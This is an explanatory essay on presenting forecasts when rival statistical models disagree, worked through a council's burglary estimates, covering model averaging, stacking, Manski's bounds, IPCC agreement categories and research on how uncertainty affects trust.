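In break-even analysis, the forecaster finds the value of an assumption at which the conclusion would reverse, then asks whether that value is believable.

Model A shows recorded burglary rising by 4% a year. Police only record burglaries that people report, so the count can rise because a larger share of victims report them. If that share has grown by 4% a year, actual burglary has not risen, so 4% is the break-even value. At that rate, if half of victims report today, about 34% did ten years ago. The council can compare that figure with a survey of victims.

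The break-even value tells the council more than a range would if people disagree about the assumption. An analyst who thinks that reporting grew by between 0% and 3% a year would put the growth in actual burglary between about +1% and +4%. A critic who thinks reporting could have grown by up to 6% would get −2% to +4%. The break-even value is the same for both, whichever range is right.

A clear decision threshold also helps. Suppose that extra officers cost $300,000 a year and that each burglary costs the victims and the town $5,000. The officers pay for themselves if they prevent at least 60 burglaries a year. If the analysts' estimates run from 80 to 200, the disagreement is large but doesn't affect whether hiring is worthwhile. If they run from 20 to 200, the council should focus on whether the officers would prevent more than 60. A range is more useful than a threshold when the exact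 size of the effect matters, such as when the council is deciding how many officers to hire.

Magnus and Vasnev (2013), in *Practical use of sensitivity in econometrics with an illustration to forecast combinations*, give a related rule for judging whether an assumption matters:

*largest tolerable sensitivity = largest tolerable change in the result ÷ worst plausible departure from the assumption*

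Model A's estimate can fall by 4 points before it no longer shows a rise in burglary. If reporting grew by at most 2% a year, the council can tolerate a sensitivity of up to 4 ÷ 2 = 2 points per point of growth in reporting. The actual sensitivity is about 1, so the assumption is safe for this purpose. Magnus and Vasnev think no universal threshold is possible, since a one-degree change that nobody notices outdoors may be too much in a chemical process. They also separate whether an assumption is true from whether it matters. For example, a survey might show beyond doubt that reporting has grown, but by far too little to cancel the rise in burglary.

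Break-even values have the same weakness as other one-at-a-time methods. Suppose the police also broadened their definition of burglary over the years, adding 2% a year to the count. Growth in reporting of only 2% a year would then cancel the rise, although neither change would do so alone. When two assumptions are doubtful, the forecaster should give the combinations that break even, which here are any pair of rates that add up to about 4%.

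### Who writes the list?

The main objection to all these methods is that the result depends on which models the analyst includes. Six of the ten burglary models show a fall, which a reader could easily take as a 60% probability that burglary is falling. If another analyst also fits the steady trend to the last 12, 15 and 18 years, with and without attempted break-ins, and all six new estimates are positive, then only 6 of 16 models, or 38%, show a fall, though nobody has learned anything new about burglary.

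Simonsohn and colleagues exclude redundant specifications, which might rule out some of those six. In their example, an analyst could use log(x + 1) or log(x + 1.1) but should not count both. Someone still has to decide when two models are too alike. Even a perfect rule for this would not turn the count into a probability. The models are not a random sample of anything, so someone would have to choose weights for them and justify the choice. Saltelli and colleagues complain that modellers treat collections of models as random samples, and that no recognised body has the authority to discourage them.

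Fixing the list of models before seeing the results limits the analyst's freedom. An ordinary analysis plan commits the researcher to a single specification, so if defensible specifications disagree, the researcher has chosen between their conclusions blindly. Simonsohn and colleagues suggest registering the whole specification curve instead. This stops an analyst from removing unwelcome models later, but not from registering a slanted list. Forecasters have usually seen the historical data already, but they can register the models now and score them on next year's figures.

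Forecasters can use out-of-sample checks to remove models from the list, whoever wrote it. They fit each model to the earlier part of the record and compare its predictions with what came next. Magnus and Vasnev did this with European interest rates, predicting one step ahead, adding the new observation and repeating. A good fit to the existing data can't replace this check. In their illustration with three data points, a curve passes through all three exactly but is unstable outside them, while a flat line at the average fits badly but is more reliable. The check works best over short horizons, because good predictions of next year's burglaries are weak evidence that a model will be right in ten years.

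Critics can also list the modelling choices to test. *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses to Explore the Impact of Different Data-Processing and Analysis* (2025) acknowledges that an analyst can still rig a multiverse analysis by adding or omitting options, and proposes collecting the options from many people. Contributors may disagree. Of the four critical letters that followed the hurricane study, one argued that the model should include an interaction between a storm's intensity and the damage it caused, and another argued that damage should be left out of the model entirely.

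Simonsohn and colleagues did not have to settle that dispute, because even with the original choice of storms and treatment of damage, changing almost any other arbitrary decision made the effect statistically insignificant. A finding is doubtful if it doesn't hold up across the analyses its own supporters accept, whatever critics would add. If it does hold up, it should still be tested on the critics' additions, which a forecaster can ask for before running anything.

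None of these checks will reveal an assumption that every model shares unless somebody thinks to question it. All ten burglary models use police counts. If victims have become more willing to report burglaries, all ten estimates of the change in burglary are too high, including the six that show a fall.

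## When should rival models be averaged into one number?

The most obvious way to get one number from several defensible models is to average their results. The average is often more accurate than a typical individual model. But it can be a value that none of the models supports, and it depends on weights that someone has to choose or estimate.

In *Bayesian model averaging*, the forecaster treats the identity of the true model as one more unknown and gives every model a probability:

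*p(y | data) = Σ p(y | Mₖ, data) × P(Mₖ | data)*

Here y is the quantity to forecast and Mₖ is one of the models. The first term on the right is that model's forecast, in the form of a probability for each possible outcome. The second is the probability that the model is true, given the data. So the averaged forecast is the sum of each model's forecast times that model's probability. The weights come from Bayes' rule:

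*P(Mₖ | data) = P(data | Mₖ) × P(Mₖ) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all the models)*

P(Mₖ) is the model's prior probability, which the forecaster assigns before seeing the data. P(data | Mₖ) is the probability of the observed data under that model. Suppose the council's analysts assign each burglary model a prior probability of 50%, and the police record is 1.5 times as probable under model A as under model B. The weights are then 60% for model A and 40% for model B.

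The analyst also has to choose priors for the unknown numbers inside each model, and these can affect the weights more than the prior probabilities of the models do. For model B, she must state beforehand how sharply the trend might bend. Suppose she uses a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50 percentage points, and the two models come out equally probable. If she widens the curve to 500 points, model B's estimate hardly moves, because both curves are practically flat over any believable bend. But model B spreads its probability over a range ten times as wide, so the observed data become about a tenth as probable under it. Its weight falls from 50% to about 9%, and the averaged growth in burglary rises from +0.5% to +3.4%.

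Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017) describe the same effect for a general case in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*. Steel (2017) notes in *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* that the weights stay sensitive to the priors however large the sample grows, whereas the estimates within each model are usually much more robust.

Bayesian model averaging also assumes that one of the listed models is true. According to *On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking* (2024), the standard software typically makes this assumption by default. If every model is wrong, the weight still moves towards the single model closest to the truth, by a particular statistical measure, as data accumulate. The variance between models then disappears from the total, and the forecaster is left with a narrow interval around a wrong model's estimate.

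Brock and colleagues think this worry should not be overstated, because it applies only to models the researcher failed to foresee, and researchers can add models as they learn. The economist Christopher Sims disagreed when they presented the paper, pointing out that the best-fitting model in a collection of false ones need not lead to the best decisions. For forecasts, Sims's objection seems stronger, since nobody believes that either a steady trend or a single bend literally generates a town's burglaries.

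### Stacking

In *stacking*, the forecaster drops the question of which model is true and looks for the mixture that predicts best. The idea goes back to a 1992 paper by David Wolpert. The forecaster leaves out one observation, fits every model to the rest, and records each model's prediction for the missing one. After doing this for all the observations, she chooses the weights that minimise the squared error of the combined prediction:

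*minimise Σᵢ (yᵢ − Σₖ wₖ fₖ,ᵢ)²*

Here yᵢ is the observation left out, fₖ,ᵢ is model k's prediction for it, and wₖ is the model's weight. The weights are normally at least zero and add up to 1. Yao and colleagues extended the method from single numbers to whole probability distributions.

Suppose model A's predictions have typically been 30 burglaries too high and model B's 40 too low. Stacking would put about 57% of the weight on A and 43% on B, because the errors then cancel (0.57 × 30 is about 0.43 × 40). With enough data, Bayesian model averaging would put nearly all the weight on A, which is closer, and leave the forecast about 30 too high. Based on simulations and real examples, Yao and colleagues recommend stacking. They would prefer to build one larger model that contains all the candidates as special cases, but that can take much more work.

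Stacking requires a record of predictions from which to estimate the models' weights. The council has at most twenty yearly counts. Predicting a left-out year in the middle is too easy a test for a forecast, because the model can use the years on both sides. Predicting later years from earlier ones is a fairer test, but it leaves even fewer predictions for estimating the weights.

### Why equal weights are hard to beat

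The forecaster can also give every model the same weight. This requires no claim that any model is true and no past record. It may look naive, but any average has a mathematical advantage over the models in it:

*squared error of the average = average squared error of the models − variance of their forecasts*

For next year, model A predicts 1,040 burglaries and model B predicts 970, so the equal-weight forecast is 1,005. If the count turns out to be 970, the equal-weight forecast is off by 35, model A by 70 and model B by 0. The squared error of the equal-weight forecast is 1,225, while the mean squared error of the two models is 2,450. The equal-weight forecast's squared error is never larger than the models' mean squared error, but it can easily be larger than the best model's, as it is here. Averaging is therefore most useful when the forecaster can't tell in advance which model will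 be best.

Magnus and Vasnev credit *The Combination of Forecasts*, by Bates and Granger (1969), as the first paper to show that combining forecasts can make them more accurate. Bates and Granger calculated weights from the variances and covariances of the models' errors, as *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) explains. A model gets a larger weight if its errors are small or tend to offset the other models' errors.

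These weights should in theory beat equal ones, but researchers have repeatedly found that simple combinations do better than sophisticated ones. The economists James Stock and Mark Watson named this the "forecast combination puzzle". *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) quotes one study that found "only a very modest case" for any weights other than equal.

The main explanation is that the forecaster has to estimate the best weights, and the estimates are unstable. Take two models with no bias, whose errors have standard deviations of 10 and 11 burglaries and a correlation of 0.8. The best possible weights are 73% and 27%. If the forecaster estimates them from twenty past forecasts, the estimate will typically miss by about 33 percentage points. The expected squared errors are:

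| Forecast | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| Worse model alone | 121 |
| Weights estimated from twenty forecasts | about 102 |
| Better model alone | 100 |
| Equal weights | 99 |
| Best possible weights, if known | 97 |

Compared with the ideal, equal weights lose about 2 points and estimated weights lose about 5. Here the estimated weights would need roughly forty yearly forecasts to do as well as equal weights. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) similarly concludes that two sets of weights must be surprisingly far apart before the difference between their forecasts means much, because uncertainty in the underlying models can easily be much larger than that difference.

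The better model may also change before the forty years are up. Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, reports that the economic indicators that would have helped to predict the American recession of 2007–09 differed from those that help in normal times. Oil prices helped to predict share prices in the 1970s but later lost their predictive value. In both cases, weights based on past accuracy would have favoured the wrong indicators.

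Equal weights aren't always best. In Magnus and Vasnev's forecasts of European interest rates, weights based on how sensitive each model was to its assumptions predicted long-term rates better than either equal weights or weights based on past accuracy. No weighting can make up for a poor set of models. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, stresses that the gains depend on the quality of the individual forecasts as well as on the weights. Any bias that all the models share, such as one from relying on police counts, remains in the average.

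### The average of +4% and −3%

Weighting the council's two estimates of the underlying trend equally gives a mean of +0.5% a year. Models A and B each give a probability of about 0.13% that the true figure lies between 0% and 1%. Averaging the two forecasts gives the same probability, so even the averaged forecast implies that the true figure is almost certainly not near +0.5%.

The probability of a rise is about 50%. A rise is almost certain under model A and almost impossible under model B, so this probability is just the weight on model A. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the mean becomes +1.9% and the probability of a rise about 70%. If the analyst chose those weights by judgement, the 70% comes from that judgement, and the council should not treat it as a finding from the police records.

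Adding a standard error does not solve the problem. From the variance split, the standard error of the equal-weight average is 3.6 points. A reader who saw "+0.5%, standard error 3.6" would probably imagine a bell curve and conclude that the truth had a 42% chance of lying within 2 points of the mean. Under the two models, the chance is about 7%, because the averaged distribution has two humps, one around +4% and one around −3%, with almost nothing between them.

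A report should therefore give an average together with the weights and the reason for them, each model's result, and the probability of each sign. The council's analysts could write: "Our two models give +4% and −3% a year. We weight them equally because we have no evidence favouring either. These weights give an average of +0.5% a year, a 50% probability of a rise and a 50% probability of a fall." Given the other figures, the council may reasonably ask whether the average adds anything.

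For next year's count, the average is more useful. A forecast of 1,005 is only 35 away from either model's prediction. If the council is ordering alarm kits for victims, and ordering far too many or too few is much worse than being slightly out, 1,005 is a sensible number to plan for. Over longer periods, averaging the models' growth rates gives a different result from averaging their forecasts. The average growth rate of 0.5% a year gives about 1,050 burglaries after ten years, but the average of the models' ten-year forecasts, 1,480 and 740, is 1,110. If the council wants to know the number of burglaries, the analyst should average the forecasts of that number rather than the growth rates.

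### Near-copies on the list

Near-copies distort an average just as they distort a count of models. The version of model A that includes attempted break-ins gives +3.6%. If someone adds it and weights all three models equally, the mean rises from +0.5% to about +1.5% and the probability of a rise goes from 50% to 67%.

Giving every model on a list equal weight favors approaches that appear on the list in several similar versions. Brock and colleagues compare this to the "red bus, blue bus" paradox in the study of consumer choice. If half of commuters take a taxi and half a red bus, painting some of the buses blue should not reduce the share who take taxis to a third. The problem also affects Bayesian model averaging, because researchers commonly give every model on the list the same prior probability. When the models differ in which variables they include, this treats the inclusion of one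 variable as independent of the inclusion of any other. Brock and colleagues find this hard to justify because, for instance, if the rule of law affects economic growth, property rights probably do too.

Brock and colleagues propose arranging the models in a tree and dividing the probability equally at each fork. In the burglary example, the first fork would be between a steady trend and one that bends, with 50% each. The two steady models would then split their half, with 25% each. The mean becomes +0.4% and the probability of a rise returns to 50%. Brock and colleagues admit that the analyst still has to use judgement to decide which differences get their own fork.

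Stacking is less vulnerable to duplicate models, because adding an exact copy of a model allows no new combinations and so cannot change the best combined prediction. A near-copy can still make the weights unstable, because the data provide little information about how to divide the weight between two models that make almost the same predictions.

### Assumptions that the data cannot test

Suppose one analyst assumes that victims' willingness to report burglary has not changed, and another assumes that it has grown by 6% a year. Both use model A for the police counts. The first concludes that actual burglary is rising by 4% a year, and the second that it is falling by about 2%. Their models predict the same police counts, so P(data | Mₖ) is the same for both and cancels out of Bayes' rule. If the models start with equal weights, their weights will still be equal after a century of police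 records.

Giacomini, Kitagawa and Volpicella (2022), in *Uncertain identification*, prove this result for a broad class of models. If no possible data could distinguish the models, and they share the same prior for everything the data can reveal, the data never change their probabilities. The usual formula still produces an average, so a reader could easily believe the data had helped set the weights.

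Giacomini and colleagues also consider models whose assumptions are too weak to give a single answer. An analyst might be willing to say only that reporting grew by between 0% and 6% a year, which puts the change in actual burglary between −2% and +4%. Ordinary Bayesian averaging would require her to choose a probability for each value in that range, although she has no basis for one. Giacomini and colleagues instead keep every choice that fits her assumptions. This gives a *set of posteriors*, a posterior being a probability distribution that takes the data into account. The average is then a range:

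*averaged estimate = w × (single estimate) + (1 − w) × (lowest to highest estimate)*

If the analyst gives equal weight to "reporting has not changed" and "reporting grew by between 0% and 6%", the averaged estimate runs from ½ × 4 + ½ × (−2) = +1% to ½ × 4 + ½ × 4 = +4%. The break-even weight on unchanged reporting is one third, and the whole range is above zero if she gives it more than that.

Giacomini and colleagues applied the method to a long-running question in economics, whether output falls after a central bank unexpectedly raises interest rates. One common model assumes that neither output nor inflation reacts within the same quarter. A weaker version drops the assumption about inflation. They averaged the two with equal weights and calculated the probability that output is lower after ten quarters:

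| Model in Giacomini and colleagues | Probability that output falls |
|---|---|
| Neither output nor inflation reacts at once | 97% |
| Only output does not react at once | 28% to 99% |
| Equal-weight average | 62% to 99% |

Publishing only the 97% would hide how much that figure depends on the assumption about inflation. For output three quarters ahead, Giacomini and colleagues found that the full range of averaged estimates is negative only if the stronger model has a prior probability above 0.28. When they replaced the weaker model with one that made no assumption about output, the threshold rose to 0.83. Few economists could claim that much confidence in an assumption that Giacomini and colleagues note is controversial.

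The method may give a range too wide to help anyone decide, and it still needs an exact prior probability for each model, even when the data cannot distinguish between the models. Giacomini and colleagues acknowledge that they treat the two kinds of ignorance differently. The break-even weight partly addresses this, because readers can compare it with their own beliefs.

### Averaging in policy work

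Brock and colleagues make the strongest case for averaging. They argue that a policymaker needs to know how likely each outcome is under each policy, including the uncertainty about the models, but does not need to know which model is true. If a report prints several models side by side, and an effect is large in one and small in another, she still has to decide how to combine them. Averaging makes that decision explicit.

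Their main example is whether countries in sub-Saharan Africa should cut tariffs to speed up economic growth. They began with 4,096 models that treated all countries alike. The averaged effect of tariffs on growth was about −0.60, with a standard deviation of 0.19. Estimates from single models ranged from −0.65 to −0.36, and two ordinary regressions gave −0.54 and −0.57. Averaging therefore left the advice unchanged and showed that it did not depend on a lucky choice of model.

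They then added 4,096 versions in which African economies could grow differently from the rest. Even with half of the prior probability, these versions had only 1.4% of the posterior probability, so the average hardly moved. But when they used only these versions, the estimated effect nearly doubled and its standard deviation roughly quadrupled. A policymaker who was convinced that African economies are different, and who relied on statistical significance, would then have decided against cutting tariffs. She could not have learned this from the averaged figure, which supported cutting them.

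The economist Eric Leeper, commenting on the paper, thought the method was too much of a "black box" for policymakers. In his experience, they need a story they can repeat when they argue with colleagues. He also observed that thousands of models may differ only in details, while the disputes that matter are between a few very different views. For example, one adviser may worry about falling prices because inflation is low, while another dismisses the risk because the money supply is growing quickly. William Brainard, another economist at the discussion, added that policymakers have their own views about which models are plausible. He would show them a few models representing the main alternatives, along with how well the data support each.

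A wide spread between models can be the most useful finding. Steel cites a 2012 study of the death penalty in which estimates of the lives saved per execution ranged from −63.6 to 20.9, depending on the assumptions. According to Steel, this spread was a critical part of the evidence behind a National Academy of Sciences report, which concluded that there was no evidence for or against deterrence. Legislators who saw only an average would not have known why they should distrust it.

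Thomas Sargent, who also commented on the paper, asked what a policymaker should do if she can't assign probabilities to the models at all. He favoured looking for policies that work acceptably under every model. Brock and colleagues leave room for this by letting her give extra weight to the worst case:

*loss to minimise = (1 − e) × average loss across the models + e × loss under the worst model*

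When e is 0, this is ordinary averaging, and when e is 1, only the model with the worst result counts. Suppose the council's new officers would prevent 100 burglaries a year under one model and 30 under another, and must prevent 60 to pay for themselves. With equal weights, the average is 65, so a council with e = 0 would hire them. A council with e = 0.2 would not, because its figure is 0.8 × 65 + 0.2 × 30 = 58. Both councils use the same models and weights, so an analyst who reports only the average of 65 decides for them how cautious to be.

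## What should the headline say when models disagree about the sign?

The average of the council's two estimates, +0.5% a year, would make a poor headline because neither model supports it. The analysts still have to write a first line, and many readers will see nothing else. They have at least five options that don't pretend to know whether burglary is rising or falling. Here is each one, written for the ten models in the multiverse analysis:

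| Form | Headline for the town | What it preserves | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust finding only | "All our estimates put the yearly change in recorded burglary at 4% or less." | A claim that none of the ten models contradicts | The disagreement about direction |
| Paired conditional statements | "If the trend has been steady for at least ten years, recorded burglary is rising by about 2% to 4% a year. If it turned recently, burglary is falling by about 2% to 3%." | The assumption behind each answer | Brevity, and any sign of which condition is more likely |
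| Bounds | "Our estimates of the yearly change in recorded burglary run from −3.4% to +4.0%." | The size of the disagreement | The reason for it |
| Agreement category | "Recorded burglary: conflicting signal." | A quick comparison with other towns or crimes | The size of the estimates and the reason they differ |
| Plain statement | "Police records do not show whether burglary is rising or falling." | A direct answer to the council's question | The possible sizes, and what evidence would help |

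### Reporting only what every model supports

A robust finding makes a good headline if it answers a question that readers have. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, has such a finding about regional temperatures. Some climate models warm so fast that they reach 2°C of global warming before the earliest date in the range that the IPCC considers very likely. In the IPCC's *Cross-Chapter Box 11.1, Figure 2*, maps of temperature change at 2°C from these fast models closely match those from the other models. A planner who wants to know how much her region will have warmed when the world reaches 2°C can therefore use all the models, even though they disagree about the date.

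The council's robust finding is less useful. It helps the council order next year's alarm kits, because every model forecasts a burglary count within about 4% of this year's. But the headline leaves out the direction, which the council asked about. Some readers would also take "4% or less" to mean that burglary is stable, although the forecasts from models A and B differ by 740 burglaries a year after ten years.

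### Giving each answer with its condition

In March 2010 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for the US Congress, forecast that a package of health care legislation would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former CBO director, reworked the figures and forecast an increase of $562 billion. The forecasts had opposite signs and were $700 billion apart. In *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude*, the economist Charles Manski (2011) points out that neither came with a margin of error, and he calls such pairs "dueling certitudes".

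Holtz-Eakin rejected the CBO's assumptions, not its arithmetic. If one report had given both figures, each with its assumptions, members of Congress could have argued about those assumptions instead of choosing the number they preferred.

A conditional statement is only useful if readers can judge whether the condition holds. "If model A is right, burglary is rising" gives the council nothing to investigate. "If the trend has been steady for at least ten years" is better, because the council can look at insurance claims or ask what changed a few years ago. Conditional statements also work best when one assumption causes most of the disagreement, as in the burglary models, which disagree mainly because they treat recent years differently. Five separate yes-or-no assumptions would require up to 32 statements.

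Central banks have faced this choice. Since 1996 the Bank of England has published its inflation forecasts as a fan chart, in which bands around a central path show how likely different outcomes are. In 2024 Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank's forecasting and recommended that it drop the fan charts and publish alternative scenarios alongside its central forecast. A scenario can show, for example, what would happen if energy prices jumped and how the Bank might respond.

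A condition about an event is easier for readers to use than one about how the economy works, because they will eventually see whether energy prices jumped but may never find out which of two models of the economy was right. When the disagreement is about the model, the forecaster can tie the condition to something observable, such as next year's burglary count.

A newspaper can still print only one of the two answers. Putting the condition before the number makes this a little harder, because the newspaper then has to cut "burglary is rising by 4%" out of a longer sentence. Readers may also assume that two answers printed side by side are equally likely. If the analysts think one condition is more plausible, they should say so and explain why.

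### Bounds that narrow as assumptions are added

To avoid false precision, Manski recommends reporting a range that follows from assumptions people can believe. He uses the term "incredible certitude" for exact predictions that rest on assumptions with little support. His law of decreasing credibility says that stronger assumptions give stronger conclusions that fewer people have reason to believe. He therefore starts with the data alone, then adds assumptions from most to least credible and shows how far each one narrows the range.

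Suppose that the council also surveys 1,000 households each year, and 800 answer. Last year 48 of those 800 said that burglars had broken in, and this year 40 did. Nobody knows about the 200 that did not answer. The total was therefore between 48 and 248 last year and between 40 and 240 this year. Ignoring sampling error, these are the possible changes in the share of households burgled:

| Assumption about households that did not answer | Change in the share burgled |
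|---|---|
| None | −20.8 to +19.2 percentage points |
| In each year, they were between one and two times as likely to have been burgled as those that answered | −2.2 to 0 points |
| In each year, they were exactly as likely to have been burgled as those that answered | −1.0 point |

Without an assumption about the missing households, the survey does not show the direction of the change. People who disagree about the exact risk to those households might still accept the assumption in the middle row, which rules out a rise. The last row gives a single number, but only by assuming the missing households are like the others.

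Official statistics rely on a similar assumption. Manski (2018), in *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, explains that American agencies assume that people who do not answer questions about income or work are similar to those who do, after adjusting for certain recorded characteristics. The agencies publish point estimates without measuring how much error this assumption could cause. Some people object that bounds without assumptions are too wide to be informative. Manski replies that the width reflects real uncertainty, and that agencies can narrow the bounds with moderate assumptions. In the table, few councils could use the range from −20.8 to +19.2, but they could use the one in the middle row.

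Adding assumptions can also lead to opposite conclusions. In 1998 Manski and Daniel Nagin studied whether young offenders in Utah were more likely to reoffend after a sentence in a residential facility or after treatment outside one. Without assuming anything about how judges chose sentences, they could draw only weak conclusions. They then tried two models. If judges pick whichever sentence makes reoffending least likely, the data suggest that confining everyone would increase reoffending compared with confining nobody. If judges confine the offenders they consider higher-risk, the data suggest it would reduce reoffending. A further assumption strengthened both conclusions, so a narrower range didn't help determine which was right. But legislators could now try to find out how Utah's judges decide.

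The same problem affects research on American laws that let people carry concealed handguns. Some researchers found that these laws reduced every category of violent crime by 5% to 8%. Others, using different models and updated data, found little effect or an increase. As with the death penalty, each analyst has to assume what would have happened without the law.

Suppose that violent crime falls by 3% in a state that passes such a law and by 5% in a neighbouring state that does not. If the two states would otherwise have had the same trend, the law increased crime by 2 percentage points. An analyst could instead assume only that the trends would have differed by at most d points:

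*lowest effect = 2 − d; highest effect = 2 + d*

The law increased crime if d is less than 2, and the direction is unknown if d is more than 2. Manski and John Pepper studied these laws in 2018 using similar limits on how much places and periods can differ. Readers who disagree about d can still use the result, as with any break-even value.

The council's range from −3.4% to +4.0% covers only the ten models that the analysts ran, whereas bounds in Manski's sense include every value that fits the data and the stated assumptions. The headline should therefore say "our estimates run from" and not "the change is between". The range also leaves out each model's margin of error and doesn't show that no estimate falls between −2.1% and +1.5%.

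### The IPCC's agreement categories

The IPCC has to describe the results of many models for places all over the world, so it can't write a pair of conditional statements for each. In the more advanced of two approaches in its Sixth Assessment Report, it puts every part of a map into one of three categories. These depend on how many models show a change above a variability threshold, meaning a change too large to be an ordinary fluctuation, and on how many models agree about the sign:

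| Models with a change above the threshold | Models that agree on the sign | Category | Mark on the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 66% | At least 80% | Robust signal | None |
| At least 66% | Less than 80% | Conflicting signal | Crossed lines |
| Less than 66% | Any share | No change or no robust signal | Diagonal lines |

If the council sets its threshold at 2% a year, eight of the ten burglary models exceed it. Six of the ten show a fall, which is less than 80%, so the signal is conflicting. If the council sets it at 2.5%, only six models exceed it, and the category becomes "no change or no robust signal". The evidence is the same in both cases, so the council should print the threshold with the category.

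That last category combines very different situations. With a threshold of 2%, ten models that all gave +1% would get the same label as a set in which five gave no change and five gave +10%. The council could plan for a small rise only in the first case. A signal can also count as robust when two of ten models disagree with the rest, so "robust" here means less than it does for a finding that holds in every model.

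Near-copies of a model distort categories just as they distort averages. Adding ten near-copies of model B would change the label to "robust fall", and adding twenty of model A instead would change it to "robust rise".

The size of the area can also change the category. The IPCC's *Figure Atlas.9* maps the projected change in South Asia's heaviest five-day rainfall by the end of the century in a high-emissions scenario. The change is robust for the region as a whole, but local rainfall varies too much for it to be robust in single grid boxes, the small areas into which a climate model divides the map.

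Burglary counts are similar. If burglaries happen independently, a neighbourhood with 20 a year will typically see chance swings of four or five, or about 22%, enough to hide a 4% trend. In a county with 10,000 burglaries a year, the typical swing is about 1%. A council that combined its neighbourhoods could therefore detect a trend that none of them showed clearly, but it still would not know whether burglary was rising in any particular neighbourhood.

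Combining areas does not help when models disagree about the whole region, as in the IPCC's example of mid-century wind speed over Central Africa, where individual models give opposite signs. But some apparent disagreement comes only from comparing models point by point. WCRP's *Inflated uncertainty in multimodel based regional climate projections* describes research which found that such comparisons discard much of the information in the models' patterns and exaggerate the uncertainty. For example, two models might both predict a wetter belt of land but place it 100 kilometres apart. They would then disagree at many points even though they agree about the region as a whole.

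### Saying that the data do not settle it

Research on whether the death penalty deters crime has produced estimates of both signs, and in this case the headline should say plainly that the evidence doesn't settle the question. In 2012, the US National Research Council found no evidence for or against deterrence and recommended that nobody use the existing studies to decide policy. This is different from finding no effect, which would be evidence against deterrence.

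Two conditional statements would have been worse here, because they would have suggested that the assumptions on each side deserved serious consideration. An earlier committee of the same body, which Manski chaired, faced this problem with two studies of cocaine policy. The RAND Corporation estimated that cutting American cocaine consumption by 1% would cost $34 million through treating users, or $783 million through controlling supply in producing countries. The Institute for Defense Analyses estimated that intercepting supplies in those countries would cost only a few tens of millions a year. Politicians cited whichever study supported the policy they favoured.

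The committee found that plausible changes to the RAND study's assumptions could change its main conclusions, and that the other study had major flaws in its assumptions, data and methods. It concluded that neither study was a sound basis for policy. The committee had no good reason to believe the condition in "If RAND is right, fund treatment", although the statement would have been valid as a conditional.

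In the burglary example, both assumptions are defensible and the council can look for evidence about them. The plain statement is then best as a first sentence, with the conditional statements after it:

"Police records do not show whether burglary is rising or falling. If the trend has been steady for at least ten years, recorded burglary is rising by about 2% to 4% a year. If it turned recently, burglary is falling by about 2% to 3%."

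A plain statement that the models disagree is also easy to abuse, because one odd model with the opposite sign can make a question look unsettled. So the analysts should identify the models on each side and explain why a competent person might choose each one.

### Do readers need a single number?

The usual objection to all these headlines is that readers want one number. In a story that Manski thinks may be apocryphal, an economist gave President Lyndon Johnson a forecast as a range, and Johnson replied, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." When Manski presented his early work on bounds in 1988, the econometrician Jerry Hausman told him that clients need a point estimate.

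Manski thinks this underestimates people. In surveys about their future jobs, income or investments, most people can give sensible probabilities, and he sees no reason why policymakers would be worse at it. If the budget rules require one figure, he would have the CBO publish a low and a high estimate and use a fixed convention to pick a point between them. That works less well when the range includes zero, because whoever writes the convention may also be choosing the sign.

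Some decisions do need a yes-or-no answer. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) often has to say whether a food is safe. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* points out that "safe" implies some acceptable level of certainty. If the decision-makers define that level, the scientists can give an unqualified answer. The council could likewise decide in advance how probable a rise must be before it hires officers. The analysts could then answer yes or no, although they would still have to justify the weights used to calculate the probability.

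The other part of the objection is that ranges reduce trust. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 participants (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020). People read a short text that contained a single figure, a figure with a range, or a figure with a statement that it could be higher or lower. Across the experiments, the range reduced trust in the figure by 0.15 standard deviations and the statement reduced it by 0.55. The statement also reduced trust in the source by 0.21 standard deviations, while the range had no clear effect on it.

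Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) found a similar result in a much larger experiment on COVID-19 statistics with 10,519 people (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*). Giving a range may have slightly reduced trust in the number, but it did not affect trust in the source.

In one experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, participants read that British unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range of 17,000 to 215,000. Including the range did not detectably reduce their trust in the number. When the text gave the range without the 116,000, trust fell by about a third of a standard deviation. The bounds headline could reduce trust in the same way, because the burglary estimates have no central figure that the analysts could defend.

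The vague sentence's effect is a reason not to use the plain statement alone. But participants had read only that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower", whereas the council's version also gives numbers and reasons. No participant in these experiments read that the direction itself was unknown. The closest case was a test on the live BBC News website with 1,531 readers. The article reported that unemployment had risen from 3.8% to 3.9%, and some readers also saw a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. The range included the old figure, so the rise was in doubt, but the article still called it a rise. Showing the range did not reduce trust. The researchers asked readers how certain and trustworthy the figure was, but not whether they still believed that unemployment had risen.

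Disagreement between experts seems to bother readers more than a wide range. Benjamin and Budescu (2018), in *The Role of Type and Source of Uncertainty*, showed 130 students pairs of forecasts of sea-level rise at ports in southern California. In one version, one expert predicted 10 inches and the other 40; in another, both predicted 10 to 40; in a third, one predicted 10 to 25 and the other 25 to 40. Every version spanned 10 to 40 inches, but the students were most confident when the experts gave the same range and least confident when they gave two different numbers. They also rated the conflicting numbers lowest on seven of eight qualities, including credibility and completeness. Whether the forecasts came from one climate model or two made no difference, so mentioning a second model may not be enough to make readers see the uncertainty.

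A follow-up with 937 valid responses tested 30 ways two ranges can overlap or differ. Participants rated ranges that partly overlapped, or where one lay inside the other, much as they rated agreement, and ranges that only touched or were completely separate much as they rated conflict. The 95% intervals of models A and B, +2% to +6% and −5% to −1%, are completely separate, so printing them would probably not make the council's readers more comfortable than printing +4% and −3%. A single range from −3.4% to +4.0% might be more popular, but partly because it hides the disagreement, so popularity is a poor reason to choose it.

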